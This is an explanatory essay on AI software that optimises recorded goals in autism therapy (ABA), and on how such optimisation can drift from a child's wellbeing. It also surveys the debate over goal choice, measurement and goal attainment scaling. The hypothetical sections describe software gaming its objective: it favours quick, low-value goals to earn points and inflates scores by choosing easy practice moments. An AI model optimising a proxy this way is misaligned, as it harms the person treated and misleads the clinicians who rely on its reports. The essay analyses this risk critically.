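# AI that optimises recorded goals in developmental therapy, and how it can drift from a person's wellbeing

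## How recorded goals, adaptive software and wellbeing are connected

Developmental interventions are programmes of teaching, therapy and support for people whose communication, learning or everyday skills develop differently from those of most people their age, for example because of autism or an intellectual disability. Autism is a lifelong condition involving differences in social communication and restricted or repetitive behaviour. About 1 in 31 eight-year-olds in the United States has it, according to the US National Academies' *The Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration* (2025). Families may turn to speech therapy, occupational therapy or a behavioural programme. Applied behaviour analysis (ABA) has the widest insurance cover of the behavioural options in the US. It is a family of therapies that change behaviour by arranging what comes before and after it, while continuously recording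 the results.

ABA is organised around recorded goals, which are behaviours written into a treatment plan, each with a rule for counting it as achieved. Software can now suggest these goals, choose the next one and adjust a session as it happens. To do this, it needs a quantity to increase, and the goal data are the obvious candidate. There is little evidence on whether increasing goal attainment also improves the person's wellbeing (how well life goes for them, including comfort, health, relationships and control over their own life). No published study appears to have followed an AI system in ordinary use and measured both goal attainment and wellbeing over time.

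### Who receives ABA and how a programme runs

The National Academies found that 35,034 of 109,073 eligible children with an autism diagnosis in US military families had an insurance claim for ABA between 2018 and 2023. More than half of those who received it were under six, and 89% were under twelve. Most had fewer than five hours a week, and only 4% had twenty or more. The providers' association recommends far more, 30 to 40 hours a week, for young children in comprehensive programmes, which work on many skills at once.

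The association's recommendations appear in the Council of Autism Service Providers' *Applied Behavior Analysis Practice Guidelines for the Treatment of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2024), which also sets out how a programme should run. A behaviour analyst, who holds at least a master's degree, first assesses the person by reading records, interviewing the family, watching the person in everyday situations and giving standardised tests, which can take 20 hours or more in total. The analyst then writes a treatment plan. Each goal describes something an observer can see and count, and has a mastery criterion, the rule that marks the goal as achieved, such as 80% correct in three sessions running.

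A behaviour technician, who has less training, delivers most of the sessions. The technician sets up a chance to perform the behaviour, helps if needed, rewards success and records the result on a data sheet or in an app. Adelson, Ciobanu and colleagues (2024), in *Family-Centric Applied Behavior Analysis Promotes Sustained Treatment Utilization*, describe how sessions are scored at Forta, a US company that trains parents to act as technicians for their own children. A session's score is the share of attempts that succeeded. A score of 80% or more usually counts as mastery, which is the signal to start a new goal.

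The analyst spends one or two hours supervising for every ten hours of sessions. If three sessions pass without adequate progress, the analyst looks for the cause. At the end of each funding period, often six months, the analyst reports to the insurer or public funder, which decides whether to pay for more. The same progress data are used to guide the teaching and to support the request for more funding, so people have a reason to want high numbers even before any software is introduced.

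The National Academies' committee judged the evidence that ABA improves skills to be strong. A review it commissioned covered 37 controlled trials of comprehensive programmes, four of them randomised, and found gains in IQ and in adaptive behaviour, meaning the practical skills of daily life. *Effectiveness and experiences of early intensive behavioral and naturalistic developmental behavior interventions*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, was more cautious. It put the gain in adaptive behaviour at about 0.3 standard deviations and rated the certainty of that figure as low. Both reviews are mainly about what children can do, which may improve without any improvement in how they feel.

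### From Sam's wellbeing to a software objective

An invented child makes the rest easier to follow. Sam is five and has few spoken words. Sam's analyst is weighing four candidate goals:

- asking for a break with a speech device, a tablet that speaks a word when Sam touches its symbol
- tolerating toothbrushing
- sitting with hands still
- making eye contact when called

People disagree sharply about whether the last two belong in a treatment plan, but they are realistic examples. An AI platform in India teaches eye contact alongside skills such as requesting help, according to *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform in Administering Therapies for Children With Autism* (Atturu, Naraganti and Rao, 2025).

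Suppose the team chooses "asking for a break" as Sam's goal. Four steps lead from Sam's life to the software's objective, the quantity it tries to raise, and each step can leave something out.

| Step | In Sam's case | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| From wellbeing to a goal | Noise and long tasks overwhelm Sam, so the team chooses "asks for a break" | Whatever matters to Sam and has no goal, such as sleep or the company of a sibling |
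| From the goal to a countable definition | Sam touches the "break" symbol within ten seconds, without help, when a task gets hard | Requests that Sam makes in another way, and whether the adult then grants the break |
| From the definition to a recorded number | Eight successes in ten chances: 80% | How upset Sam was, and anything the technician did not see |
| From the number to an objective | The software earns one point for each goal mastered in six months | The difference in worth between one goal and another |

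The last row matters because software that adds up mastered goals treats them all as equal. A person learning to ask for relief counts the same as a person learning to keep their hands still. The Council of Autism Service Providers notes that no consensus or guideline defines success as a percentage of goals mastered, partly because goals are so hard to equate.

Wellbeing seems a better target for the software than recorded goals, but timing is one obstacle to using it. Goal data arrive every session, while broad outcomes such as quality of life may not change at all during treatment, as the Council's guidelines acknowledge. For a similar reason, *Predicting Behavioral Target Mastery With Age, Intensity and Duration* repeats an argument from earlier work that mastered objectives are useful as an outcome because they register short-term change that standard diagnostic scales were not designed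 to detect. That is a good reason to record mastered objectives, but they don't measure how Sam's life is going. The field's own terms reflect this distinction. *Beyond Behavior Reduction*, a clinical perspective on ABA in the community, separately defines reducing unwanted behaviour, adaptive functioning and quality of life, and its definition of quality of life includes how the person feels.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

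A proxy is a measured quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. Sam's 80% is a proxy for being able to get relief when things are too much. The share of goals mastered in six months is a much looser proxy for Sam's wellbeing. Proxies are unavoidable, and many work well as long as people only monitor them. Proxy drift is a growing gap between a proxy and what it stands for, caused or widened by efforts to raise the proxy.

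In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where this had happened to relationships that had looked stable in past data. The version most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

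The Council of Autism Service Providers warns that patients may benefit less from ABA if funders define success as the percentage of goals mastered, because this measure rewards setting easy goals. Its guidelines add that mastery of every goal in six months may mean that the plan was too modest. The warning concerns people, since an analyst under pressure can write easy goals without using software.

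Software can apply the pressure more steadily. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to favour the actions that earned more of it. Such algorithms can order therapy tasks to maximise engagement or skill acquisition, according to *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* (Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis, 2026). Other software is less directly involved in therapy sessions. *Machine learning determination of applied behavioral analysis treatment plan type* (Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues, 2023) describes a model, tested on the records of 359 patients, that recommends how intensive a programme should be but does not change its goals.

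Suppose the software predicts that Sam will take four weeks to master eye contact, six for still hands, twelve for asking for a break and fourteen for tolerating toothbrushing, and that Sam works on one goal at a time for 26 weeks. Asking for a break and tolerating toothbrushing would fill the whole period and earn two points. The only way to earn three is to combine eye contact and still hands with one of the longer goals. Software that maximises points will therefore always include the two goals whose value to Sam is most in doubt, because they are quick and the objective doesn't measure what each goal is worth.

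### Bad goals, noisy measures and drift

Drift is one possible explanation for a good score with a poor result, but the goal may also have been bad from the start. Suppose that Sam's hand movements are a way of staying calm. Sitting with hands still then deprives Sam of that, whether or not software is involved. The remedy is to drop the goal, since having the technician count more accurately would not prevent the loss.

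Or the measure may have been noisy before anyone tried to raise the score. A technician who cannot watch Sam's hands continuously may divide ten minutes into 20 intervals and check at the end of each whether they are moving. If Sam's hands move for 20 seconds in total, the true figure is about 3%, but the recorded figure may be 0% one day and 10% the next, depending on when the movements occur, with no change in Sam. According to the Council's guidelines, interval methods yield only estimates. Longer or more frequent observation reduces the error.

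Unlike the other two faults, drift begins with a reasonably good measure that somebody then optimises. At first, Sam's score for asking for a break may well follow Sam's real ability to get relief. If software then chooses when to offer the practice, it will favour the moments when Sam succeeds most often, which are mid-morning, with the tablet within reach, on tasks that are only slightly annoying. The score climbs to 95% because the practice situations have changed, but Sam is no better off than before in a loud classroom with the tablet in a bag. Every entry on the data sheet is correct and the goal is still a good one, so neither a more careful technician nor a better choice of goal would have prevented this.

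In practice the faults occur together, and a graph of rising scores looks much the same whichever ones are present. Telling them apart requires information from outside the score, such as Sam's opinion of the goal, a second observer's account, or a check somewhere the software has no influence.

### What studies have measured so far

The argument that software could make developmental therapy drift from a person's wellbeing rests mostly on analogy with other fields and on reasoning like that in Sam's case. Direct evidence would require recording goals mastered and repeatedly measuring wellbeing in the same people while their therapy uses such software.

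Among the software studies, the one by Atturu and colleagues comes closest to testing this connection. The platform set each child three goals and assigned three more once the child had mastered them. The researchers followed the children for twelve months and reported scores for autism severity, social maturity, general development and language. They did not use a quality-of-life scale or publish how many goals the children mastered, so the study can't show whether the two are related. They do mention that parents and therapists saw few problems such as disturbed sleep. The comparison between users and non-users is also weak, because 35 children used the platform consistently and only five did not. Social age, a score for everyday social competence, rose by about 13 months in the users and 11 in the non-users, but some increase would be expected as children grow a year older. One of the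 three authors works for the company that makes the platform.

Reviews suggest the gap is general. Kuca, Stencel and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported therapeutic interventions for autism spectrum disorder*, found 14 studies that tested AI-based interventions with autistic people over several sessions. Half of the studies gave each participant seven hours or less, and none included adults. The review lists no quality-of-life scale among the outcome measures. The closest measures are self-reported anxiety in a study of job-interview training, and heart-rate and skin-sensor readings in a classroom study. Mitsea and colleagues gathered 24 randomised trials across autism, attention deficit disorders and other conditions, but looked for gains in skills. They call for larger and longer trials to see whether early gains lead to lasting improvements in daily functioning.

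*Quality of life in a family-centric applied behavior analysis model* (Ciobanu, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) tracked goal data and quality of life at Forta and reports that they improved together. This is weak support for optimism. Of 211 families in treatment, only three had completed the quality-of-life questionnaire twice. Clinicians wrote the plans, and the study did not evaluate any AI. The questionnaire is mainly about the parent's quality of life, and the parent who filled it in had also delivered the therapy and recorded the scores. The three families' totals rose by 12.2, 4.5 and 2.4 points. The family whose child had the best goal record, a steady 95% success rate, had the smallest rise. That family's score on the part of the questionnaire about the child fell from 97.3 to 89.9, a change too small to count as reliable on that scale.

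## Choosing goals and deciding who chooses them

Somebody has to decide what Sam should learn before a technician can score Sam's first attempt. Behaviour analysts have had written standards for that decision since 1968, which require a goal to matter to the people it affects. This leaves a lot of room for disagreement when Sam, Sam's parents, the school and the analyst want different things.

### What makes a goal worth teaching

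Donald Baer, Montrose Wolf and Todd Risley set out the defining features of ABA in 1968. One was that the work should be "applied", meaning that an analyst chooses a behaviour because it matters to society and not because it suits a theory. In their example, a laboratory researcher might study eating to learn about metabolism, whereas an applied researcher would study it because some children eat too little. This requirement rules out trivial targets, but it helps less in deciding whether to target eye contact, because many people around Sam care whether a child looks at them.

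In 1978 Wolf added a safeguard called social validity, which is whether a therapy's goals, methods and results are acceptable and important to those affected. Wolf argued that analysts should ask the people who use a service and give their answers "the same status" as objective measurement. *Kind Extinction*, a later paper on withholding rewards, quotes that phrase with approval. By Wolf's standard, an analyst with a graph showing that Sam's hands stay still would also have to find out whether anyone, Sam included, thinks still hands are worth having.

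In *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, Leaf, Cihon and colleagues (2021) defend ABA against most of its critics but concede that published studies seldom give autistic people a part in choosing goals. They add that it is unclear whether clinics do better. According to *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions*, researchers who collect opinions usually ask parents or staff, and the team that delivered the therapy generally hands out the questionnaire, which makes complaining awkward. Agana, Sidener and colleagues (2026), in *Social validity as an interactive process*, observe that researchers often collect these opinions only once, after the intervention. By then, the person may already have spent months on the goal. Agana and colleagues discuss using the answers to change the intervention as it goes along.

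Goals can be judged by what they lead to, as well as by their social validity, which concerns what people think of them. Rosales-Ruiz and Baer (1997) defined a behavioural cusp as a skill that opens up further learning. Bosch and Fuqua (2001), in *Behavioral Cusps*, give the example of walking. A child who can walk reaches siblings and the family pet, and those encounters may in turn teach social play, running and dancing. They suggested that analysts rank possible targets by such long-term benefits, but acknowledged that a cusp can be identified only by its effects. An analyst can test in advance whether stickers will work as a reward for a particular child, but had no comparable test for cusps, so Bosch and Fuqua could offer only preliminary criteria.

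Asking for a break may well be a behavioural cusp for Sam, because it might let Sam stay in a noisy classroom long enough to make a friend. Nobody will know for a year or so whether it does.

Current guidance draws on these ideas. The Council of Autism Service Providers expects analysts to consider the present and future value of a behaviour, and to make reasonable efforts to develop goals with the person and any guardians. *Toward Socially Meaningful Case Conceptualization* (Taylor, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the risks to a person's quality of life. For Sam, that would mean listing threats to a good life, such as untreated toothache or having no way out of a loud room, before anyone used a checklist of skills.

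### Normal functioning as the goal

The best-known study in the field's history, *Behavioral Treatment and Normal Educational and Intellectual Functioning in Young Autistic Children* (Lovaas, 1987), had a different goal. It reported on 19 children who began treatment before the age of four and received about 40 hours a week for at least two years. A comparison group of 19 received ten hours a week or less, and another 21 had no contact with the project. Staff availability, not random assignment, determined which children received the intensive treatment.

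To count as a success, a child had to score in the normal range on an IQ test, complete first grade in an ordinary class, and move up to second grade. Nine of the 19 children met these criteria, as did one of the 40 in the two comparison groups. Lovaas wrote that school staff described the successful children as "indistinguishable from their normal friends".

The treatment goals followed from that aim. In the first year, therapists worked to reduce aggression and self-stimulatory behaviour, and to teach children to comply with simple requests, imitate and play suitably with toys. For the pre-treatment assessments, an observer watched videotapes of each child playing and counted hand-flapping, rocking and lining up objects as self-stimulation, and pushing a toy truck along the floor as appropriate play. Agreement between observers on self-stimulation averaged 91%, which makes the count reliable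 but doesn't show whether a child who lines up trucks has a problem.

Looking non-autistic mattered outside the sessions as well. The project tried hard to place children in ordinary preschools, and occasionally withheld the diagnosis to do so. If a child became known as autistic at one school, the project encouraged the family to try another and start afresh. This sounds harsh now, but the alternatives then were grim. Lovaas compared the cost of a special-education teacher for two years, about $40,000, with nearly $2 million for each person who needed lifelong institutional care.

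None of the success criteria directly recorded whether a child was happy. Lovaas argued that school placement reflects social and emotional functioning as well as academic progress. This is partly true, because a miserable child may not cope in an ordinary class, but a child can also cope under great strain. A 1993 follow-up, whose abstract appears on Autism Partnership's *General information* page, found eight of the nine successful children indistinguishable from average children on tests of intelligence and adaptive behaviour. These are real abilities, and parents had good reason to want them. The ideal of being indistinguishable has lasted, and *The potential benefits of intensive behavioral intervention*, a page on a provider's website at lovaas.com, still lists it among the results some children achieve.

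### The case against rewarding passing

Neurodiversity advocates see autism as a form of human variation that others should accept and accommodate, and reject the aim of making autistic people non-autistic. Ne'eman (2021), in *When Disability Is Defined by Behavior, Outcome Measures Should Not Promote "Passing"*, applies this view to the measures that researchers and clinicians use.

Ne'eman argues that because clinicians have no blood test or scan for autism and must diagnose it by behaviour, they may be tempted to treat a reduction in autistic behaviour as proof that a therapy has worked. This measure improves whenever the person looks less autistic, even if their life has not got better. One way to look less autistic is to pass, which means hiding a stigmatised identity by imitating the majority. Many autistic people call this masking or camouflaging. Passing takes effort, and Ne'eman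 cites research linking it with poor mental health. A clinician who follows this measure may therefore be rewarding something that hurts the person.

Ne'eman objects that critics currently have to show that a particular autistic trait does not need suppressing. Ne'eman would reverse this burden, so that clinicians leave autistic traits alone unless suppressing them is necessary to prevent harm and is also the least onerous way for the autistic person to prevent it.

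One of Ne'eman's examples is a scale of repetitive behaviour that researchers adapted from one for obsessive-compulsive disorder and have used as a main outcome in clinical trials. Compulsions distress people with that disorder, but autistic people generally repeat things for pleasure or to steady themselves. The adapted scale covers hand-flapping, lining up objects, drawing a favourite subject and rereading the same book, so a drug or therapy could improve the score by taking away things the child enjoys. Ne'eman suggests keeping only the harmful behaviours in the scale, or using it only to describe people, not to judge their progress.

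Many autistic people find eye contact hard and show attention in other ways, so it can be a poor measure of communication. If Sam has to concentrate on looking, Sam may take in less of what the adult is saying. Making Sam's conversation look more typical would then make it harder for Sam to communicate.

Ne'eman considers it appropriate to address self-injury, which is harmful in itself, and to teach communication and other skills, however disabled the person is. Harm to other people can also justify changing behaviour, though clinicians should check that the harm is real. A parent's wish for a child to look normal is not enough. An autistic person may choose to pass as non-autistic on some occasions, for example to avoid prejudice, but Ne'eman objects to making passing part of everyone's outcome measure.

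I think the criticism of the measures withstands most replies, because a falling count of traits would not show that life had improved even if passing as non-autistic did no harm. The rule about leaving traits alone depends more on the evidence of harm. Schuck, Tagavi and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the critique, pointed out in *Neurodiversity and Autism Intervention* (2021) that research had linked masking with poor mental health but had not shown that masking was the cause.

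Other critics worry more about obedience than appearance. *Social Validity of Pivotal Response Treatment for Young Autistic Children* reports that some fear therapies which reward compliance teach children that they have no say over what happens to them, which could affect their physical safety. A child also needs to know when to refuse, so "follows instructions" may be a less harmless goal than it looks. Leadbitter, Buckle and colleagues (2021), in *Autistic Self-Advocacy and the Neurodiversity Movement*, want researchers to stop using norms as the standard and to consider how well a child's surroundings suit the child and what autistic people would prioritise.

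### Replies from analysts, reformers and families

Leaf and colleagues accept much of this. Their group includes parents and autistic people as well as behaviour analysts, two of whom worked with Lovaas for years. They hold that clients must take part in choosing goals whenever possible, that caregivers should choose for them when it is not, and that an analyst should never pick a goal just to check off an item on a standard assessment. If the family disagrees with a recommendation, the analyst should hear their reasons, explain the case for the goal and look for one that everybody accepts. If they can't find one, the analyst may need to refer the family elsewhere.

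They argue that the client's wishes alone should not decide the goals, since someone who wants only to get better at video games may need help finding other goals too. They also don't blame the method for bad goals, because the same teaching can help a child learn to say "I don't want to do that".

Leaf and colleagues disagree with Ne'eman most sharply over repetitive movements. They hope for a more tolerant world but think analysts must prepare clients for the current one, where such movements put other people off. They also cite reviews that reported no harm from reducing the movements and found that it generally came with desirable changes, such as more play and communication. The lack of reported harm is weak evidence because, as Schuck and colleagues note, research on non-drug autism therapies seldom looks for adverse events. The gains in play and communication deserve more weight because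 they bear on whether the movements were getting in the child's way.

Leaf and colleagues also doubt that Lovaas's most successful children were masking, because the outcome measures were standardised and objective. This is a fair point about IQ, since a child cannot pretend to solve a puzzle. But it does not apply to whether a child seemed typical to a teacher, because a child who hid every autistic trait would also seem typical.

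The two sides partly agree. Leaf and colleagues want people to have the skills to choose whether to adapt to a situation, and Ne'eman allows adults to make that choice. They still disagree about whether to teach those skills in advance to a five-year-old like Sam, who can't yet choose and will bear the burden of the practice now.

Schuck and colleagues attempt a reconciliation. Three of the eleven are autistic, and most have worked as clinicians in the therapies they recommend, which go by the name of naturalistic developmental behavioural interventions. These take place in play and daily routines, follow the child's interests and use natural rewards, so that a child who asks for a ball gets the ball. Their most useful contribution, though, is a way of sorting goals by purpose:

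- Waiting in line is a reasonable goal, because it gives a child access to more places.
- Taking a bath and turning off the television before bed are reasonable too, even if the child dislikes them, as many children do.
- Always hugging relatives goodbye is not, because it ignores discomfort with touch and puts compliance above consent.
- Talking less about a favourite subject may make conversation smoother for others while teaching a young child to mask.
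- Gestures can go either way. Pointing to ask for something helps the child communicate, whereas waving more in order to look friendly does not.

They suggest that clinicians imagine the client as an adult reading the old plan, and ask whether that adult would find reasonable support in it or an attempt to erase who they were. The exercise depends on the clinician's imagination, and real adults differ, but it forces the clinician to think past the next six months.

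A naturalistic method does not guarantee a good goal, since a therapist could use an enjoyable game to teach eye contact. Schuck and colleagues acknowledge that studies of naturalistic therapies often report reduced autism severity as a success, and that no study had compared these therapies with traditional ABA on quality of life. According to *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis*, behavior analysts rarely receive training in these methods.

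Much of this can seem remote to families of people who injure themselves severely. Ne'eman quotes Manuel Casanova, a critic of neurodiversity, who said "it’s not a blessing to have head-banging, eye-gouging or self-biting". One of the earliest behavioural studies, which Leaf and colleagues describe, taught an autistic boy to wear the glasses he needed to keep his sight. Six months later he was still wearing them, and his mother reported that his tantrums and sleeping problems had gone. Any reasonable account of his wellbeing would include these changes.

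Ne'eman's exception covers the head-banging and, I think, the glasses. It does not resolve who speaks for a person with very high support needs who cannot say what they want. Autistic adults who write articles may have little in common with that person, and parents who know the person well have never lived as an autistic child. In *Building on Common Ground*, a comparison from April 2026, parents of young autistic children rated ABA-based early intervention above 5 on average for being appropriate, effective and acceptable, while autistic adults' averages ran from 3.48 to 4.00. These were parents of young autistic children in general, so the figures can't show what families facing severe self-injury think.

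Ne'eman's criticism had widened by September 2026. *Questioning the growing use of an autism therapy that may be ineffective* (Feldscher, 2026), a Harvard news article, reports Ne'eman's view that ABA is growing "often at kids' expense". The article describes centres that urge parents to buy as many hours as possible, up to 40 a week, whatever the child's age or needs, and raises the concern that ABA is crowding out more effective treatments. Better goals would not answer this objection, because an hour Sam spends on an excellent goal is still an hour away from speech therapy or play. In the field's own discussions, the client's experience has gained prominence alongside social validity and the therapeutic relationship, according to *Competence and Care*, a review from October 2026.

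### Four questions to ask of each goal

A team can write Sam's plan without settling the whole dispute. For each goal, it can ask who wants it, whom the present behaviour harms, whether changing the surroundings would work as well, and what Sam would lose by achieving it.

Asking Sam is harder than asking Sam's parents, but it can be done. Sam can sort picture cards of activities into ones to keep and ones to avoid. Staff can note smiles, requests to continue, protests and attempts to leave, as Schuck and colleagues propose. Leaf and colleagues mention a method called concurrent chains, in which a person repeatedly chooses between signals that each lead to a different version of the session. If Sam keeps touching the green card, which leads to practice with music, the team learns something about Sam's preference. These methods are better at showing what Sam thinks of a session than what Sam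 would think of a goal ten years from now. They can also show when Sam gives or withdraws assent, which is a person's agreement to take part where they cannot give legal consent.

The answers for Sam might look like this.

| Goal | Who wants it? | Whom does the present behaviour harm? | Would changing the surroundings serve as well? | What might Sam lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a break | Sam, who already pushes hard tasks away; parents and school | Sam, who becomes overwhelmed | Partly: quieter rooms and shorter tasks help, but Sam can't always have them | Little, provided that adults grant the break |
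| Tolerating toothbrushing | Parents and dentist; Sam resists | Sam, through decay and pain | Partly: a softer brush, plain toothpaste, Sam holding the brush | Some power to refuse a painful sensation |
| Sitting with hands still | The teacher | Usually nobody | Yes, if the teacher and classmates get used to the movement | A way of staying calm |
| Making eye contact when called | The teacher and a grandparent | Nobody, unless Sam also misses warnings | Yes: adults can accept another sign of attention | Comfort, and perhaps the thread of what the adult is saying |

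Asking for a break does well on every question, but people will still disagree about how soon Sam should have to wait for one. Leaf and colleagues value learning to wait and to tolerate disappointment, so an analyst who agrees with them might soon start delaying some breaks. Others would grant every request for months so that Sam learns to trust the device. Both positions are reasonable, and the right pace probably depends on how distressed Sam is while waiting.

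Hardly anyone disputes that Sam's teeth need cleaning, but people disagree about how much distress is acceptable. Schuck and colleagues expect some discomfort when any young child has to do something dull, but think the clinician should reconsider after an intense or unexpected reaction. A dentist who has treated abscesses in frightened children may accept more distress than an autistic adult who remembers being held down. Rewording the goal as "brushes with a brush Sam has chosen, and can pause" helps because it protects the teeth and leaves Sam some control.

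For the "still hands" goal, the team should first find out whether the movement gets in Sam's way. If Sam plays and uses the speech device while flapping, there is no harm to prevent, and the team would drop the goal under Ne'eman's rule. If Sam's hands are too busy to touch the symbols, a narrower goal such as "reaches for the device when Sam wants something" addresses the problem without requiring stillness. Suppose instead that the movement doesn't get in Sam's way, but classmates avoid Sam because of it. A parent may say that the classmates won't change by September and that Sam is lonely now. An autistic adviser may reply that the classmates are causing the harm, yet Sam would have to work all day to fix it. Some facts would help, such as whether the classmates would include Sam if Sam sat still. Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about who should bear the burden.

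The goal of making eye contact when called mixes two purposes. Sam must notice a shout and stop when near a road, which justifies a goal such as "stops or turns when someone calls". Looking the caller in the eye adds nothing to Sam's safety. An analyst might argue that looking at faces helps a child learn language, but Ne'eman doubts this for people who get less information from faces than others do. The team could check whether Sam follows more instructions when looking at the speaker than when looking elsewhere.

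Still hands and eye contact come off worst here, yet they are the two goals that the point-scoring software always included.

### What software inherits from past plans

Developers can also build software that recommends goals by learning from treatment plans that analysts have written, as Kohli and colleagues did in a 2022 study. In a simple version, developers train a model on each past client's age, test scores, existing skills and planned goals, so that it learns which goals tend to go with which kinds of client. They then hide the goals in some plans and check how often the model predicts them correctly.

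A high score on that check shows that the model agrees with past analysts, not that they chose well. Suppose that 60% of old plans for children like Sam include eye contact and 30% include asking for a break. The model will rank eye contact higher, and the check will score that ranking as correct. Lovaas's idea of success, or a checklist's standard of typical development, can shape Sam's goals this way even if no developer endorsed it.

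Such data omit most of what the four questions would reveal. A plan may list "makes eye contact" without recording that a grandparent asked for it or that the child cried. Goals that the family refused may not be recorded at all. Changes to the child's surroundings are especially likely to be missing. If a school solved a noise problem with headphones and a quiet corner, the analyst may never have written a goal about it. A model trained only on goals has no record of that success and can learn to recommend only changes in the child.

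Software can also preserve analysts' old preferences after they have changed their minds. Suppose that analysts, left to themselves, would now choose eye contact for only 30% of children like Sam. The software, trained on the older plans, still suggests it for all of them. If analysts accept the suggestion for half of the remaining children, another 35% get the goal, bringing the total to 65%. The next version of the model then trains on plans in which eye contact is more common than before, although analysts' own support for it has halved.

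Deleting eye contact from the list of permitted goals would prevent the most obvious case, but the same aim could survive as "orients to the speaker's face", which a program that matches words would process as a different goal. A better record would include who asked for each goal, its purpose, how the person responded and which alternatives the team tried. Schuck and colleagues recommend hiring autistic consultants to review goals. Consultants could also label old plans before a developer trains a model on them, though their labels would bring their own judgements into the model. Where consultants and families disagree, as they might over Sam's hands, the analyst who has to decide would not see the disagreement in a single ranked list.

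## Turning a goal into a number, and what the number can hide

Suppose Sam's team settles on four goals: asking for a break, brushing teeth with a brush Sam has chosen, reaching for the speech device when Sam wants something, and stopping or turning when someone calls. Before a technician can record any of them, the analyst must decide what counts. Pushing a worksheet away might count as asking for a break, while touching the symbol might not if the technician had just glanced at the tablet. Depending on these decisions, the same afternoon could be scored as 40% or 80%.

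### Counting a behaviour

The analyst starts with a definition that a stranger could apply. "Asks for a break when a task gets hard" is too loose, because people judge hardness differently, so the analyst might start the ten seconds for touching the symbol after Sam's second error in a row. This makes the count more consistent, but it leaves out the times when Sam is overwhelmed without making errors.

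The analyst then chooses how to record the behaviour. Suppose someone watches Sam for ten minutes and sees ten bouts of hand-flapping, each lasting two seconds.

| Way of recording | What the observer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Counts each burst of flapping | 10 |
| Duration | Times the flapping with a stopwatch | 20 seconds, or 3% of the time |
| Partial-interval sampling | Divides the time into 20 intervals and marks each one in which Sam flaps at all | 50%, if each burst falls within a different interval |
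| Whole-interval sampling | Marks only the intervals that flapping fills completely | 0% |
| Momentary sampling | Looks only at the end of each interval | Usually between 0% and 10% |

Frequency works well for brief, distinct acts, and duration works well for behaviours like crying. Interval sampling suits a technician who has to teach while recording. An analyst who switched from partial-interval to momentary sampling halfway through a plan could report a large fall in flapping even if Sam flapped as much as before.

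For skills, technicians usually record the percentage correct. *Internet of Things (IoT)-Enhanced Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA) for Special Education Needs*, a study of 15 pupils, used this method and assessed whether a pupil could do the task without prompts. A prompt is any help from the adult, such as guiding Sam's hand, pointing at the symbol or asking "What do you need?" Technicians normally give plenty of help at first and gradually withdraw it, noting the level of help each time. Prompts are awkward when the technician doesn't notice giving them, for example by always sliding the tablet closer just before Sam needs it.

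To check the data, a second observer can score the same session independently. The simplest index is the percentage of intervals on which the two agree, but this can be misleadingly high when the behaviour is rare. If each observer marks flapping in two of 20 intervals, and they choose different ones, they agree on the other 16. Their agreement is 80%, even though they never marked flapping in the same interval. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance, is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both observers may miss the sliding tablet.

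### When a goal counts as mastered

The mastery criterion turns a series of percentages into a yes or a no. The pupils in the Internet of Things study had to score over 80% in three sessions in a row or over 90% in two. In *Life skills evaluation in a kindergarten special education classroom*, children had to get eight out of ten right when taught in a group, or five out of six when taught alone. The rule can also vary within an experiment. In the first phase of *Effects of Antecedent and Consequence Secondary Targets on Intraverbal Teaching*, children had to get four out of five right in three blocks in a row for the main targets, but in only one block for the secondary ones.

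These differences affect how easily a child can meet a goal by luck. Suppose a child has a 60% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and no learning takes place. In a session of ten attempts, the child has a 17% chance of scoring 80% or more. The chance of "mastering" the goal within ten sessions is 84% if the rule requires one such session, but about 3% if it requires three in a row.

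Stricter mastery rules also seem to predict whether a skill lasts. *MIEBL*, a paper on measuring mastery, describes a review of 136 studies in which higher criteria tended to go with better results at follow-up. It also cites an experiment in which children retained skills about equally well whether they had to score 90% in one session of 15 attempts or pass three sessions. More attempts in one session may therefore replace additional sessions.

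Few teams check whether progress lasts. Of the 15 ABA studies in *Ins and Outs of Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA) Intervention*, only three planned a follow-up. If Sam masters asking for a break in March but has stopped doing it by June, the goal may still count as a success in the six-month report.

### Goal attainment scaling

Recording only whether a goal was met loses information and treats a hard goal like an easy one. Goal attainment scaling addresses both problems by grading each person's progress against what the team expected of that person. Kiresuk and Sherman proposed it in 1968, in *Goal Attainment Scaling*, for a Minneapolis mental health centre whose outpatients were aged 16 to 80. Giving everyone the same tests meant measuring many people on things unrelated to their problems. "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!" one clinician protested, referring to a standard personality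 test.

Before treatment begins, the team describes up to five results for each goal. The expected result scores 0, better ones score +1 and +2, and worse ones score −1 and −2. *Use of Goal Attainment Scaling to Measure Educational and Rehabilitation Improvements* advises varying only one thing along the scale, such as how often the child does something or how much help the child needs. Sam's scale for asking for a break could count unprompted requests in ten hard moments. Sam makes one at the start and six after six months.

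| Score | Scale as the team agreed it | Scale set one step easier |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 0 (expected) | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 |
| +1 | 6 or 7 | 4 or 5 |
| +2 | 8 or more | 6 or more |

Six requests earn +1 on the first scale and +2 on the second.

The team then combines the goals into a single figure called a T-score:

T = 50 + 10 Σwx / √((1−ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

In this formula, x is the score on each goal, w is the weight the team gives it, and Σ means the sum over all goals. ρ (rho) is the assumed average correlation between goals, since a person who does well on one may also do well on others. Kiresuk and Sherman suggested using 0.3 when nobody has a better figure. If the team has set its expectations well, each x averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the expression under the square root is then the variance of the weighted total. Dividing the weighted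 total by that square root, multiplying by 10 and adding 50 gives a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

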